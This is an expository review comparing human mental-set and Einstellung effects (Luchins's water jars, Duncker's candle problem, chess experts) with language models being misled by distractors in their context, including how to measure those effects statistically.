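# Mental set effects and in-context distractors in language-model reasoning

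## Mental sets, distractors and how their effect is measured

A mental set is a readiness to approach a problem in a particular way. It usually saves effort, but it can hide a better approach. Psychologists have studied mental sets in people since the first half of the twentieth century. Language models, which write text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, show failures that look similar. Something in the preceding text, or a problem's resemblance to one from their training, can make them miss an answer they would otherwise find. The similarity between the two kinds of failure depends a good deal on how one measures them.

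In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins reported that people who had just solved a run of similar problems with one method tended to reuse it, even when a simpler one would work. One problem was to measure out 18 units of water with three jars that hold 15, 39 and 3 units. Filling the first and third jars is enough, but people used to the longer method tended to fill the middle jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18).

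One irrelevant sentence can cause a model to answer a problem incorrectly. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a school problem about Maria, who pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months and wants to buy enough for a year. Prompted to reason step by step, the model correctly answered $48. The researchers then added that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months, and the same prompt produced $96. A prompt to split the problem into parts produced $960, because the model assumed the soap lasted ten months, and a prompt to write a small program produced $192.

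The people with the jars show an Einstellung effect, in which a mental set hinders problem solving because a familiar method comes to mind and keeps the solver from finding a better one. Their long method still gives the right answer, because they are working on what psychologists call a critical problem, which both the practised method and a simpler one solve. Counting right answers therefore can't reveal the effect there, and the experimenter has to look at the method. On an extinction problem, the practised method fails and a simple one works. Functional fixedness, the subject of Karl Duncker's candle problem, is a failure to see that an object can be used for something other than its usual purpose. For example, someone who needs a weight may overlook the hammer on the bench.

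A model's context is all the text it has received or produced by the time it writes its next word. A distractor is content in the context that does not change the right answer but may change the model's answer. This definition avoids the word "irrelevant" because that word would group together sentences that would probably affect the model differently. For example, *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) puts four sentences before the question of which continent Greece is on: Messi is a football player, Japan is in Asia, Greece is in Asia, and "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". None of them supplies the right answer. Some off-topic text also helps. When asked to complete a sentence about what language people speak in Argentina, the model leaned towards "love" and "football" until a sentence about Russian in Russia was placed first.

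A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The models that got the problem about Maria's soap wrong were older and did not have this training.

### Four sources of pull

Papers on distraction often run together things that pull a model off course in different ways.

The nearest counterpart to the jar problems is a context that repeats one solution method. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models. The models first saw sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, then sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which have a shortcut that the first kind lacks: cancel the sevens and add 5 and 9. The earlier sums mostly raised accuracy and did not change the number of steps in the models' solutions. Each condition had only six problems, so a single problem changes the score by 17 points, and the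 test was very unlikely to detect a mental set. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues still interpret the models' three-step solutions as a sign of a mental set, but this does not follow, because the models also used three steps without the earlier sums.

Irrelevant but salient text, like the neighbour's shampoo, does not suggest a method for solving the problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) found short sentences that mislead reasoning models when added to the end of a maths problem, even though they do not change the problem's meaning.

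A model's own failed attempt differs from other distractors because it addresses the same problem the model is trying to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for the tendency of such attempts to lead a model into new errors of similar structure. The wrong drafts in their main test were not necessarily the tested model's own, since they came from the three open-weight models that did best on the task.

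The last source is a familiar problem learned in training, so the context may contain only the question. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, started from riddles such as one in which a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday (the horse's name is Friday). They then removed the trick, so that the cowboy leaves on Monday and counting the days explains it. Nine models, all running without extended reasoning, got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the genuine ones.

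An experimenter can delete a stray sentence, a failed draft or a set of earlier examples and see what the model does without it. The riddles have nothing to delete, so the experimenter has to compare each one with a twin problem and argue that the twin is no harder.

### The paired test

When a distractor can be deleted, the standard measurement is a paired test in which the same model gets the same problem with and without the distractor, and nothing else changes. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran eleven datasets in four versions: clean, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a hard negative, a distractor written to resemble the material the question needs. Cheng and colleagues tested models with no draft and with one or two wrong drafts. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a scripted user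 pushes back, and compared each with a control that left out only the pushback line.

Pairing matters because problems differ so much in difficulty. Write c for accuracy on the clean problems, known as clean accuracy, and d for accuracy with the distractor. Then

Var(c − d) = Var(c) + Var(d) − 2 Cov(c, d).

Problems that are hard without the distractor are mostly hard with it, so scores on the same problems have positive covariance, which reduces the noise in their difference. A model that gets half the questions right on a 164-question test has a standard error of about 4 points on that single score, by the calculation in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). In one of that paper's examples, a paired comparison with one answer per question gave a borderline z-score of 1.7, and averaging five answers per question raised it to 3.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends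 comparing scores question by question and sampling several answers to each question.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines distraction as the change in the log-probability of a given answer when the context is added. This measure doesn't score answers as right or wrong, and it detects shifts too small to change the answer. It can also be positive, as with Argentina.

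### Points and relative drops

The drop in points is c − d. The relative drop, (c − d)/c, is the share of clean accuracy lost. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as they do for the invented pair at the top of this table.

| Case | Clean | With distractor | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Invented model B | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
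| Shi and colleagues: worked example in the prompt | 95.0 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 24% |
| Shi and colleagues: no worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 34% |
| Lee and colleagues: Gemini-2.5-Pro, hard negatives | 77.8 | 48.0 | 29.8 | 38% |
| Lee and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negatives | 32.4 | 6.3 | 26.1 | 81% |
| Cheng and colleagues: GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 maths, one wrong draft | 51.9 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 66% |

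*Lost in the Noise* reports in its abstract a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That is a relative drop, and it comes from the small Llama model in the table, which lost fewer points than Gemini-2.5-Pro. The figure is so high partly because the paper uses a harmonic mean, which one very low score can bring close to zero, and this model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a smaller but still large relative drop of 45%.

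Shi and colleagues also report a much stricter score, the share of base problems that a model solves under every added sentence. With a worked example in the prompt, this score was 6%, while plain accuracy was 72.4%. The score tends to fall as the number of variants grows. Their test had an average of 40 variants per problem, and if a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each one correctly, it would solve all 40 for only about 13% of problems.

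### Blocked and missing solutions

When a model gives a wrong answer to a problem with a distractor, the distractor may have caused the error, or the model may have been unable to solve the problem even without it. A solution is blocked if the model finds it reliably without the distractor but misses it when the distractor is present. Distinguishing a blocked solution from a lack of ability takes many runs per problem, because language models usually choose words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

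A model might attempt each of three problems 20 times without a distractor and 20 times with one. It solves the first problem 19 times without the distractor and 4 times with it, so the distractor blocks the solution. It solves the second once without the distractor and never with it, so there was little to block. It solves the third 10 times without the distractor and 9 times with it, so the distractor had almost no effect. But with only one run per condition, the third problem could easily appear as solved without the distractor and failed with it.

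More runs make it possible to detect smaller differences. For a problem that a model gets right half the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is 12.5 points with 16 runs, the number Cheng and colleagues used, and 7 points with 50. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used 50 runs to compare successive versions of GPT-5, which poses the same problem as measuring the effect of distractors. They cite an earlier study in which single runs missed 42% of the items whose success rate had reliably changed and flagged 25% of the items that had not changed. They count an item as changed only if the change in its success rate is statistically significant and at least 20 points. To see how many changes chance alone would produce, they shuffled the version labels and repeated the whole procedure, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced none. One could run the same check with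 "clean" and "distractor" as the labels.

There is decent evidence that the solutions in the soap experiment were blocked. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each problem with its irrelevant sentence included, at least one was right for 99.7% of the problems. This is a lenient standard, since a model with a 15% chance of success per run would meet it 96% of the time. But with the same prompts, the models had solved about 95% of the base problems before the irrelevant sentences were added, so they rarely lacked the ability to solve them.

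### The selection trap

To study blocked solutions, an experimenter might keep only the problems that a model can solve, by running each problem once without a distractor and discarding the failures. The experimenter then adds the distractor to the remaining problems and counts how many the model gets wrong. Clean accuracy on these problems appears to be 100%, so any shortfall appears to be due to the distractor.

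Now leave out the distractor. Let p be the model's chance of solving a given problem on any one run, and let runs be independent. A problem survives the first run with probability p, and the model solves it on both runs with probability p². So the expected accuracy when the survivors are tested again, unchanged, is

E[p²] / E[p],

where E is the average over all the problems. This equals 1 only if the model always solves every problem that it ever solves. Take 100 problems, half with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.5. The first run keeps 45 + 25 = 70 of them. On the second run the model solves 40.5 + 12.5 = 53. That gives 0.53/0.70, about 76%, and a drop of 24 points has appeared with no distractor at all. If a real distractor then brought accuracy on the survivors down to 60%, the experimenter would report a 40-point effect when the true one is 16.

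Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model that was trained repeatedly and given a fresh exam of 2,340 programming items. After the first round of training, the success rate fell by 37 points on items the untrained model had answered correctly and rose by about 4 points on items it had missed. Because the untrained model had answered only 8.3% of the items correctly, the two shifts nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Looking at the first group alone would have wrongly suggested a large overall decline.

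Several published robustness scores are calculated this way. *CORE* (2025), a paper on teaching mathematical concepts to models, reports "retention under distractors", which is accuracy on the questions each model had already solved without them. Each answer is a majority vote over 21 samples. Voting makes the results on most problems more consistently right or wrong, so fewer correct answers are due to luck, but it doesn't help with problems where the vote could easily go either way. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because a model that is more consistent on clean questions will show better retention even if distractors affect it no less. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses a similar retention score and, for one comparison, keeps only questions that all eight models answered correctly at first. Every model is then compared on the same questions, but some of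 each model's correct first answers may still be due to luck.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose organisers label only problems with a measured clean accuracy of 1. They base each label on the largest drop in accuracy across seven kinds of rewrite. The largest of seven noisy measurements tends to be too large, which adds a second bias in the same direction. One of the seven kinds of rewrite also makes the problem contradictory, which changes the right answer, so it is not a distractor in the sense used here.

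This is easy to fix. Researchers can choose the problems on one batch of clean runs and measure clean accuracy on a new batch, or they can add a control arm in which nothing changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control, a null test on two samples of the same model. If the model always picks its most probable next word, an identical rerun will mostly repeat the first run and hide the effect of selection, so a harmless rewording makes a better control.

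Cheng and colleagues also avoid this trap, but they do it by keeping problems on which their reference models had at least two right and two wrong answers, and comparing the result with a measured clean rate. Their figures therefore cover only problems of medium difficulty, 10 of the 30 in the AIME 2024 set. Huang and Zhang found that the effects of pushback are several times larger on items where a model is nearly undecided, so a drop on such a subset probably overstates the drop on the whole benchmark.

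### Three explanations

The failures that remain after careful measurement have three competing explanations. One is that models form something like a mental set from the examples and attempts in their context. Another is that distraction comes from copying and competition for attention. The main evidence for this is contextual entrainment, which Niu and colleagues describe as a rise in a model's probability for any token (a word or piece of a word) that has already appeared in its context, even a random one. The third is that fixation comes from training, as with the cowboy's horse. These explanations lead to different expectations about which content does harm, whether longer reasoning helps a model overcome that harm, and whether remedies that work on people should work on a machine.

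## The water-jar and candle experiments

Luchins based his 1942 experiment on unpublished work that Karl Duncker and a colleague named Zener did in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. Duncker and Zener had people solve several problems in the same way, then gave them one with an obvious shortcut, which they usually overlooked. According to Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951), Luchins turned this into a standard test and gave it to thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling.

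### The jar problems

Luchins's participants worked on paper, so each problem was arithmetic with the sizes of three jars, A, B and C. After a warm-up with two jars, they got ten problems in a fixed order.

| Problems | Example | Long method, B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five practice problems | 21, 127 and 3 to make 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | None |
| Two critical problems | 23, 49 and 3 to make 20 | 49 − 23 − 6 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
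| One extinction problem | 28, 76 and 3 to make 25 | 76 − 28 − 6 = 42 (wrong) | 28 − 3 = 25 |
| Two more critical problems | 18, 48 and 4 to make 22 | 48 − 18 − 8 = 22 | 18 + 4 = 22 |

In the first example, the long method reduces the water in jar B from 127 units to 106, then 103, then 100. The short method uses only jars A and C.

A control group skipped the practice problems and started with the critical ones. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of experts* that more than 80% of the people who had practised used the long method on the first two critical problems. On the extinction problem, 64% of those who had practised failed, compared with 5% of the control group. Shulman reports that one group of college freshmen used the long method for 77% of their solutions to the critical problems.

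The extinction problem gives the stronger evidence. On a critical problem, someone might notice both methods and still choose the long one, but on the extinction problem there is no reason to keep using it. Nearly everyone in the control group solved the extinction problem, so the practice must have caused most of the failures.

Luchins also said that the number of practice problems made no difference beyond the first, but gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested the claim on 81 undergraduates, who did between 0 and 40 practice problems.

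| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Luchins was wrong about the extinction problem, where failures became common only after 20 or 40 practice problems. He was closer to right about the critical problems, where a single practice problem produced most of the effect. Each group had only 9 to 21 people, judging by the percentages and totals, so the differences between neighbouring rows don't mean much.

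The row for five practice problems is surprising. Luchins also used five, and 64% of his participants failed the extinction problem, but all of these students solved it. One likely reason is that Luchins tested people with a much wider range of schooling. The well-known failure rate depends heavily on who takes the test.

### The candle and the box

Duncker's candle problem appeared in a German book in 1935 and in English in 1945. In the original version, as Preis describes it, people had to attach three lighted candles to a door, and the available objects included small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and use them as shelves.

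Duncker gave one group empty boxes and another group boxes holding the candles, tacks and matches needed for the task. All seven people with empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of the seven with full boxes did. Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 with larger groups and a 20-minute limit. In his version, 24 of 28 people (86%) succeeded with empty boxes and 12 of 29 (41%) with full boxes.

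The groups differ only in whether the boxes are full or empty. Participants in both groups know that boxes hold things, have the same objects, and need the same solution. The high success rate with empty boxes shows that people can think of using a box as a shelf, but they have more trouble when the box is already in use as a container. The full boxes serve the same purpose as Luchins's practice problems, and the group with empty boxes is the control.

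*Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* reviews this work and gives Duncker's own explanation, that people fixated on the objects' usual functions. Another possibility is that people see a box full of tacks as a supply of tacks, and so may never notice the box as a separate object they could use. That is a different mistake from noticing the box but failing to see a second use for it. Comparing full and empty boxes can't separate the two explanations, although experiments that label the objects help.

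Functional fixedness may also matter less in harder problems. Munoz-Rubke et al. (2018) found that misleading knowledge of what objects are for got people stuck on simple puzzles but played no role in more difficult ones. This could be because people can fail at hard puzzles for many other reasons.

### Chess players

*Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes a short-term mental set, which people form by repeating a solution, from a long-term one, which comes from knowledge they already have. Experts might be especially prone to the long-term kind because their methods have become automatic, or less prone to it because they know more alternatives.

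The evidence before the chess studies was mixed. One often-cited experiment found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found the opposite. In another study, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word-association test when the words suggested misleading baseball answers. Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies tested experts outside their own field, since knowing about baseball does not make someone an expert in word association.

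In an earlier chess study by Pertti Saariluoma, twelve players first solved four chess problems with the smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to force an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. They then saw a position that they could solve the same way but that also had two shorter solutions, and ten of the twelve missed both. Next, half the players practised one of the shorter solutions and half practised the other. When they saw the same position again, each group used the solution it had just practised and missed the other shorter one.

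Bilalić and colleagues checked whether players could find the shorter solution when the smothered mate was impossible, which Saariluoma had not done. They left out the practice problems because strong players already know the smothered mate well. In their critical position, the smothered mate wins in five moves and a less familiar sequence wins in three. In the extinction version, one black bishop stands on a different square, which rules out the smothered mate but leaves the three-move win. The players had unlimited time to look for the shortest win.

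The table shows how many players found the three-move win. Skill is in standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Level | Skill | Players | Critical position | Extinction position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
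| Class B | 1 | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

Twenty-three of the stronger players missed the three-move win in the critical position, and all of them found it in the extinction position. The critical position seems to have blocked the solution. Seeing this nearly identical position first also slowed players down rather than helping them. In a further comparison that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, similar players who saw only the extinction position solved it in 37 seconds on average, while players who had seen the critical position first took 78 seconds.

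Other experts underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve of them, who predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. The actual figures were 18% and 0%. The players who missed it were surprised too. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, one insisted that the position must have been different, saying "I would have noticed such a simple solution".

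Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game. The estimate comes from comparing stronger players on the critical position with weaker players on the extinction position. International Masters did about as well on the critical position (50%, or three of six) as Class A players did on the extinction position (63%, or five of eight), but these groups are small. Candidate Masters match Class C players only because nobody in either group found the win, so that comparison is weak evidence of the gap's size. The researchers found similar gaps with other positions, where they asked for the best move instead of the shortest win.

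In chess, expertise did not stop the familiar idea from coming to mind, but the best players got past it. All the players, including the Grand Masters, noticed the smothered mate first. The Grand Masters then found the better solution within a few seconds, and most of the others did not.

### Where the players looked

Players said that they had looked for a shorter win after spotting the smothered mate. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, checked this by tracking the eye movements of expert chess players (Candidate Masters). Again, none of them found the shorter win in the critical position. Even while they believed they were looking for something else, they looked mostly at the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the three-move win.

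A second group saw only the extinction position. At first they divided their attention about equally between squares relevant to the solution and other squares. They began to focus on the relevant ones shortly before they announced the answer.

Bilalić and colleagues explain this as a loop. A familiar feature of the position brings a known pattern to mind, and the player then attends to the squares that fit it. The player therefore sees more evidence for the familiar solution and less for any other, which makes the familiar solution seem right. The player does not notice this and sincerely reports having searched with an open mind.

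The eye movements alone do not prove that attention causes the failure. The failure could also explain where players look, since a player who has not found a better move has little reason to look at the squares it involves. The slower solving times after the critical position help support the attention explanation, because players still seem distracted by the smothered mate in the extinction position, where it no longer works.

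Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave experts and novices positions with a familiar move and a better move in a different part of the board. When the familiar move was good, players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the better move gradually looked away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere. A familiar move therefore seems to hold attention mainly when it is good enough to play.

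### Age, culture and species

Young adults seem to recover best from the mental set on the jar problems. Luchins compared 140 ten-year-olds, 79 college students and 21 adults averaging 43 years old. On the extinction problem, 68% of the children, 56% of the students and 69% of the older adults showed the Einstellung effect. In a 1952 study, Ross found that 29% of adults averaging 37 years old failed the extinction problem, compared with 65% of those averaging 61.

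These figures are hard to combine. Luchins's 43-year-olds did much worse than Ross's 37-year-olds, and six years of ageing can't plausibly explain a gap of 40 points. Differences in schooling and in how the experimenters ran the test probably matter at least as much as age. Children may also fail the extinction problem because they find the arithmetic hard, so one would need to know how often children fail it without practice to attribute their failures to a mental set.

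Functional fixedness has a clearer pattern in childhood. In a task like Duncker's, children of six and seven took longer to use a box as a support if they had first seen it used as a container. Five-year-olds were just as fast either way, and did better than the older children after seeing the box used as a container. Younger children rarely beat older ones at solving problems, so the older children probably did not do worse for lack of ability. Defeyter and German (2003) argue that children's concept of what an object is for changes profoundly between the ages of five and seven. Older children know more about the purposes of objects, and this knowledge slows them down on the task.

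*Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* found functional fixedness among Shuar adolescents in the Ecuadorian Amazon, who have limited access to objects with highly specialised functions. This is evidence against the idea that functional fixedness comes mainly from growing up with many specialised tools and learning to think of every object as having one purpose. It doesn't rule out differences in degree between cultures.

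Culture seems to affect how readily people give up a practised method. Sarah Pope and colleagues developed a touchscreen task in which participants learn to touch two squares in the right order and then a triangle. Later the triangle is visible from the start, and touching it straight away earns the same reward. Semi-nomadic Himba herders in Namibia took this shortcut more often than Western participants.

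Other primates took the shortcut even more often. In *Baboons (Papio papio), but not humans, break cognitive set in a visuomotor task* (2015), Pope and colleagues found that baboons readily used it, while most people kept touching the squares. In a later experiment, about 70% of capuchin and rhesus monkeys took the shortcut the first time it was available, compared with only one of 60 people.

Monkeys may still form mental sets. People may persist with the practised sequence because they think the experimenter wants them to, a concern monkeys presumably don't have. Some other animals do persist with a practised method. Shulman let ten rats run to food along a short, direct path, then used a harness to make each of them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. After the harness came off, the rats took the long path far more often than they had before the training. They may have learned that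 something would pull them away from the short path, so the experiment does not show that they had forgotten it or failed to notice it.

### Saving effort

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for why people stay with a familiar method. The simplest is that doing so saves effort. Shulman points out that a practised person can solve a critical jar problem by the long method in a few seconds. Finding the short method would probably take longer.

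Suppose that checking for a shortcut takes s seconds and that the solver thinks there is a probability q of finding one. If the shortcut would save g seconds on each of n remaining problems, checking is worthwhile only if

q × g × n > s.

After five problems with no shortcut, a solver might reasonably set q, the probability of a shortcut, at 0.1. If a shortcut would save 10 seconds on each of five problems, the expected saving is 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5 seconds, so a 20-second check would waste time.

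Participants' reports partly support this explanation. In *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies*, the experimenters told some participants that one elaborate formula would solve all six of their jar problems. These participants worked quickly but missed the simpler solutions to the last three problems. They said they had kept using the formula because it was fast and convenient, and because they thought they were expected to.

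More recently, two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, tested whether people avoid both the effort of representing a task in detail and the effort of switching to a new representation. A mathematical model that penalized both kinds of effort explained people's good and poor choices and their reaction times.

*When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* reports that people with a high working memory capacity, who can keep more information in mind at once, tended towards longer solutions on the jar task and missed shorter ones when they became available. The long method may take these people so little effort that they have no reason to look for another. Or, as the paper suggests, they may simply prefer complicated strategies.

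The best evidence for effort-saving comes from the group in Crooks and McNeil's experiment that did ten practice problems. None of them used the short method on both critical problems, but all solved the extinction problem moments later, so they could find the short method when they needed it. The instructions also told them to work as quickly as possible, which gave them a good reason to reuse a method that worked.

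Effort-saving does not explain failures on the extinction problem, because a method that gives the wrong answer saves no effort. More than half the students given 40 practice problems failed it, although tiredness or boredom may have contributed by then. Stress seems to affect the two kinds of problem differently. In a 1950 experiment that Shulman describes, Robert Harris put some participants under emotional stress. They were more rigid than the other participants on the extinction problem but did not use the long method more often on the critical problem.

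The chess results are evidence both for and against this explanation. The players were asked to find the shortest win, so they had a reason to keep looking, and those who found it searched no longer than those who missed it. Effort alone can't explain why some players succeeded. But none of them searched for long. Masters and Candidate Masters who missed the shorter win typically gave up about 8 seconds after spotting the smothered mate. In the extinction position, where they had no other solution, Masters took 44 seconds on average to find the same win and Candidate Masters took 120. Many of them might have found it in the critical position if they had kept looking. Finding a good solution seems to have made them stop early as well as directing their attention to the wrong squares.

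### Habit strength

Luchins saw the effect as a harmful habit. Psychology Software Tools reproduces a passage from his 1942 monograph in which he describes what happens when "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual". On this view, each use of a method makes it more likely to come to mind next time.

Theories of skill acquisition describe this in more detail. In John Anderson's ACT-R theory, a familiar problem activates the strongest rule connected with it. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, people store a memory of each solution, and these memories race against each other and against a general method for working out the answer. The more often people have used a solution, the more memories of it they have, and the more likely one of those memories is to win.

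The effect of practice on the extinction problem supports this view, as does Saariluoma's finding that players switched to whichever short solution they had practised last. A related theory predicts that very long practice will make people more flexible again, because a fully automatic method leaves them free to think about the task. Crooks and McNeil found no sign of this with up to 40 problems.

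The effect of a single practice problem is harder for the habit view to explain. One problem reduced the share of students using the short method on both critical problems from 76% to 22%, a large effect for a habit they had only one chance to practice. Some of these students probably had a working method and saw no reason to look for another.

Another difficulty is that Grand Masters must know the smothered mate at least as well as weaker players, yet it trapped them less. Bilalić and colleagues reply that the best players also have stronger memories of the less familiar solution, so it comes to mind soon after the first one. This is plausible, but they did not measure how strong either memory was. Without that, one could explain almost any result by saying that players chose the solution they remembered more strongly.

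### Biased attention

The attention explanation concerns what happens after the familiar idea comes to mind, so it is compatible with the habit-strength explanation. Habit could determine which idea comes first, and attention could then keep the solver from finding another.

The main evidence comes from eye-tracking studies in chess, but studies of the jar task have similar findings. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes think-aloud studies in which people searching for a new solution kept starting with the wrong jar, and eye-tracking work in which people who never switched methods kept attending to the numbers in the practised solution.

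Researchers use jar problems partly because participants need no expertise. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* tested 60 Japanese undergraduates on a version with five jars. In one problem, the jars held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units and the target was 14. The practised method was 79 − 24 − 41 and the better one was 79 − 65. The two methods share only the 79-unit jar, so researchers can compare how people who find the better method and people who miss it distribute their attention.

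Attention explains failures on the extinction problem better than effort-saving does. It also explains why players were slow to find the three-move win even after the smothered mate became impossible. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Sheridan and Reingold's players could look away from a familiar move when it was bad. People must also judge whether the familiar idea is good enough, which affects how long they attend to it.

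### A wrong representation of the problem

Duncker starts from how people understand the problem. Someone who sees a box only as a container does not consider using it as a shelf, and searching longer among the objects they think are available will not help. To solve the problem, they have to restructure it by changing how they think of its parts or dropping an assumption about them. This often happens suddenly, and the solution then seems obvious.

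The candle experiments support this explanation, and the results with children support it more strongly. Five-year-olds are less fixed than seven-year-olds. The habit view also predicts this, because a habit of using boxes as containers should grow with experience, but the change between those ages is abrupt and happens when children's ideas about what objects are for are also changing. The Shuar results suggest that people form such ideas even without many specialised objects around them.

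The representation explanation is less convincing for the water-jar problems. The short method uses two of the same three numbers and the same arithmetic, so there is no hidden function to discover. Saying that people come to see each problem as "a B − A − 2C problem" adds little to the claim that they have learned a habit. Similarly, the chess players needed to look at other squares for longer, not to form a new idea of what any piece could do. Most of them found the shorter win as soon as the position gave them a reason to look for it.

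## What breaks a set in people

Each explanation of mental set suggests a remedy. If people keep a familiar method to save effort, giving them a good reason to look for another should be enough. If the method has become a strong habit, they may need less practice with it, or time for it to fade. If they misunderstand the parts of a problem, describing the parts differently might help. Psychologists have tried all of these remedies, and most help some people, but hardly any help everyone.

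### Warnings and pressure

When Luchins warned some participants "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). This looks like a large improvement, since most practised participants normally used the long method. The comparison is rough, because the warned participants may have worked on different problems.

The warning may work by letting people know they are allowed to look for another method. When Luchins showed participants the short method, some objected, "You did not teach us that method." *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (Pope-Caldwell and Washburn, 2022) quotes this reply and describes a similar result from Pope's task with two squares and a triangle, in which American participants took the shortcut much more often after hearing "Don't be afraid to try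 new things". Neither instruction hints at the better method. In the effort calculation, both probably raise q, the solver's estimate of the chance that a shortcut exists.

General advice has limits, though. In the opening of a 1950 paper, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Abraham and Edith Luchins call earlier attempts to prevent or weaken the effect mostly ineffective. In *Mind the Trap*, a 2012 study of mindfulness, the researchers told everyone to use the simplest and shortest solution, but some people still used the long one. People who had just taken a mindfulness course did so less than people on a waiting list, but they may also have been trying harder because they had just finished a course. Thinking aloud doesn't seem to help. In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) found an Einstellung effect of about the same size whether or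 not people talked through the jar problems.

Time pressure strengthens a set. Luchins found that people in a hurry kept using the long method even when the short one would have saved them time. Malter, who studied motivation in the jar task, also lists time pressure among the things that strengthen a set. Milton Rokeach varied how long people had to think between seeing a problem and writing down a solution, and Shulman reports that the groups with the least time gave the most rigid solutions.

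Effort-saving can explain some of this, since searching takes a larger share of the time when there is little of it. It does not explain Richard Christie's 1950 finding that participants he had frustrated with an unsolvable task tried the long method more often on the extinction problem, where it gives the wrong answer. In another experiment from that year, Emory Cowen led people to expect an unflattering report on their personality. Those who received one were more rigid on the jar problems than those who received praise instead. Reassurance may therefore help, although the harm done by the bad report could account for the whole difference.

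### When the old method fails

The critical problems that follow the extinction problem show whether people go back to the long method once it works again. The table gives the share of students in Crooks and McNeil's experiment who used the short method on both critical problems in each pair.

| Practice problems | Before the extinction problem | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
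| 5 | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 38% |
| 40 | 7% | 29% |

Most students who did up to ten practice problems used the short method afterwards, but most who did 20 or 40 did not. One reason is that many students with the most practice got the extinction problem wrong. They wrote their answers on a sheet and moved on, so some may never have noticed that the long method had failed.

The size of the recovery is uncertain. The percentages in the table imply that 52 of the 81 students used the short method on both later problems, but Crooks and McNeil's text gives 44. Either number is well above the 24 who did so before the extinction problem. A more serious weakness is that every student got the extinction problem, so there was no control group. Even the students with no practice improved, which suggests that some of the gain came from working on more jar problems.

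The chess experiments are stronger evidence that blocking the old method helps people find the new one, since every player who had missed the shorter win found it once the smothered mate was impossible.

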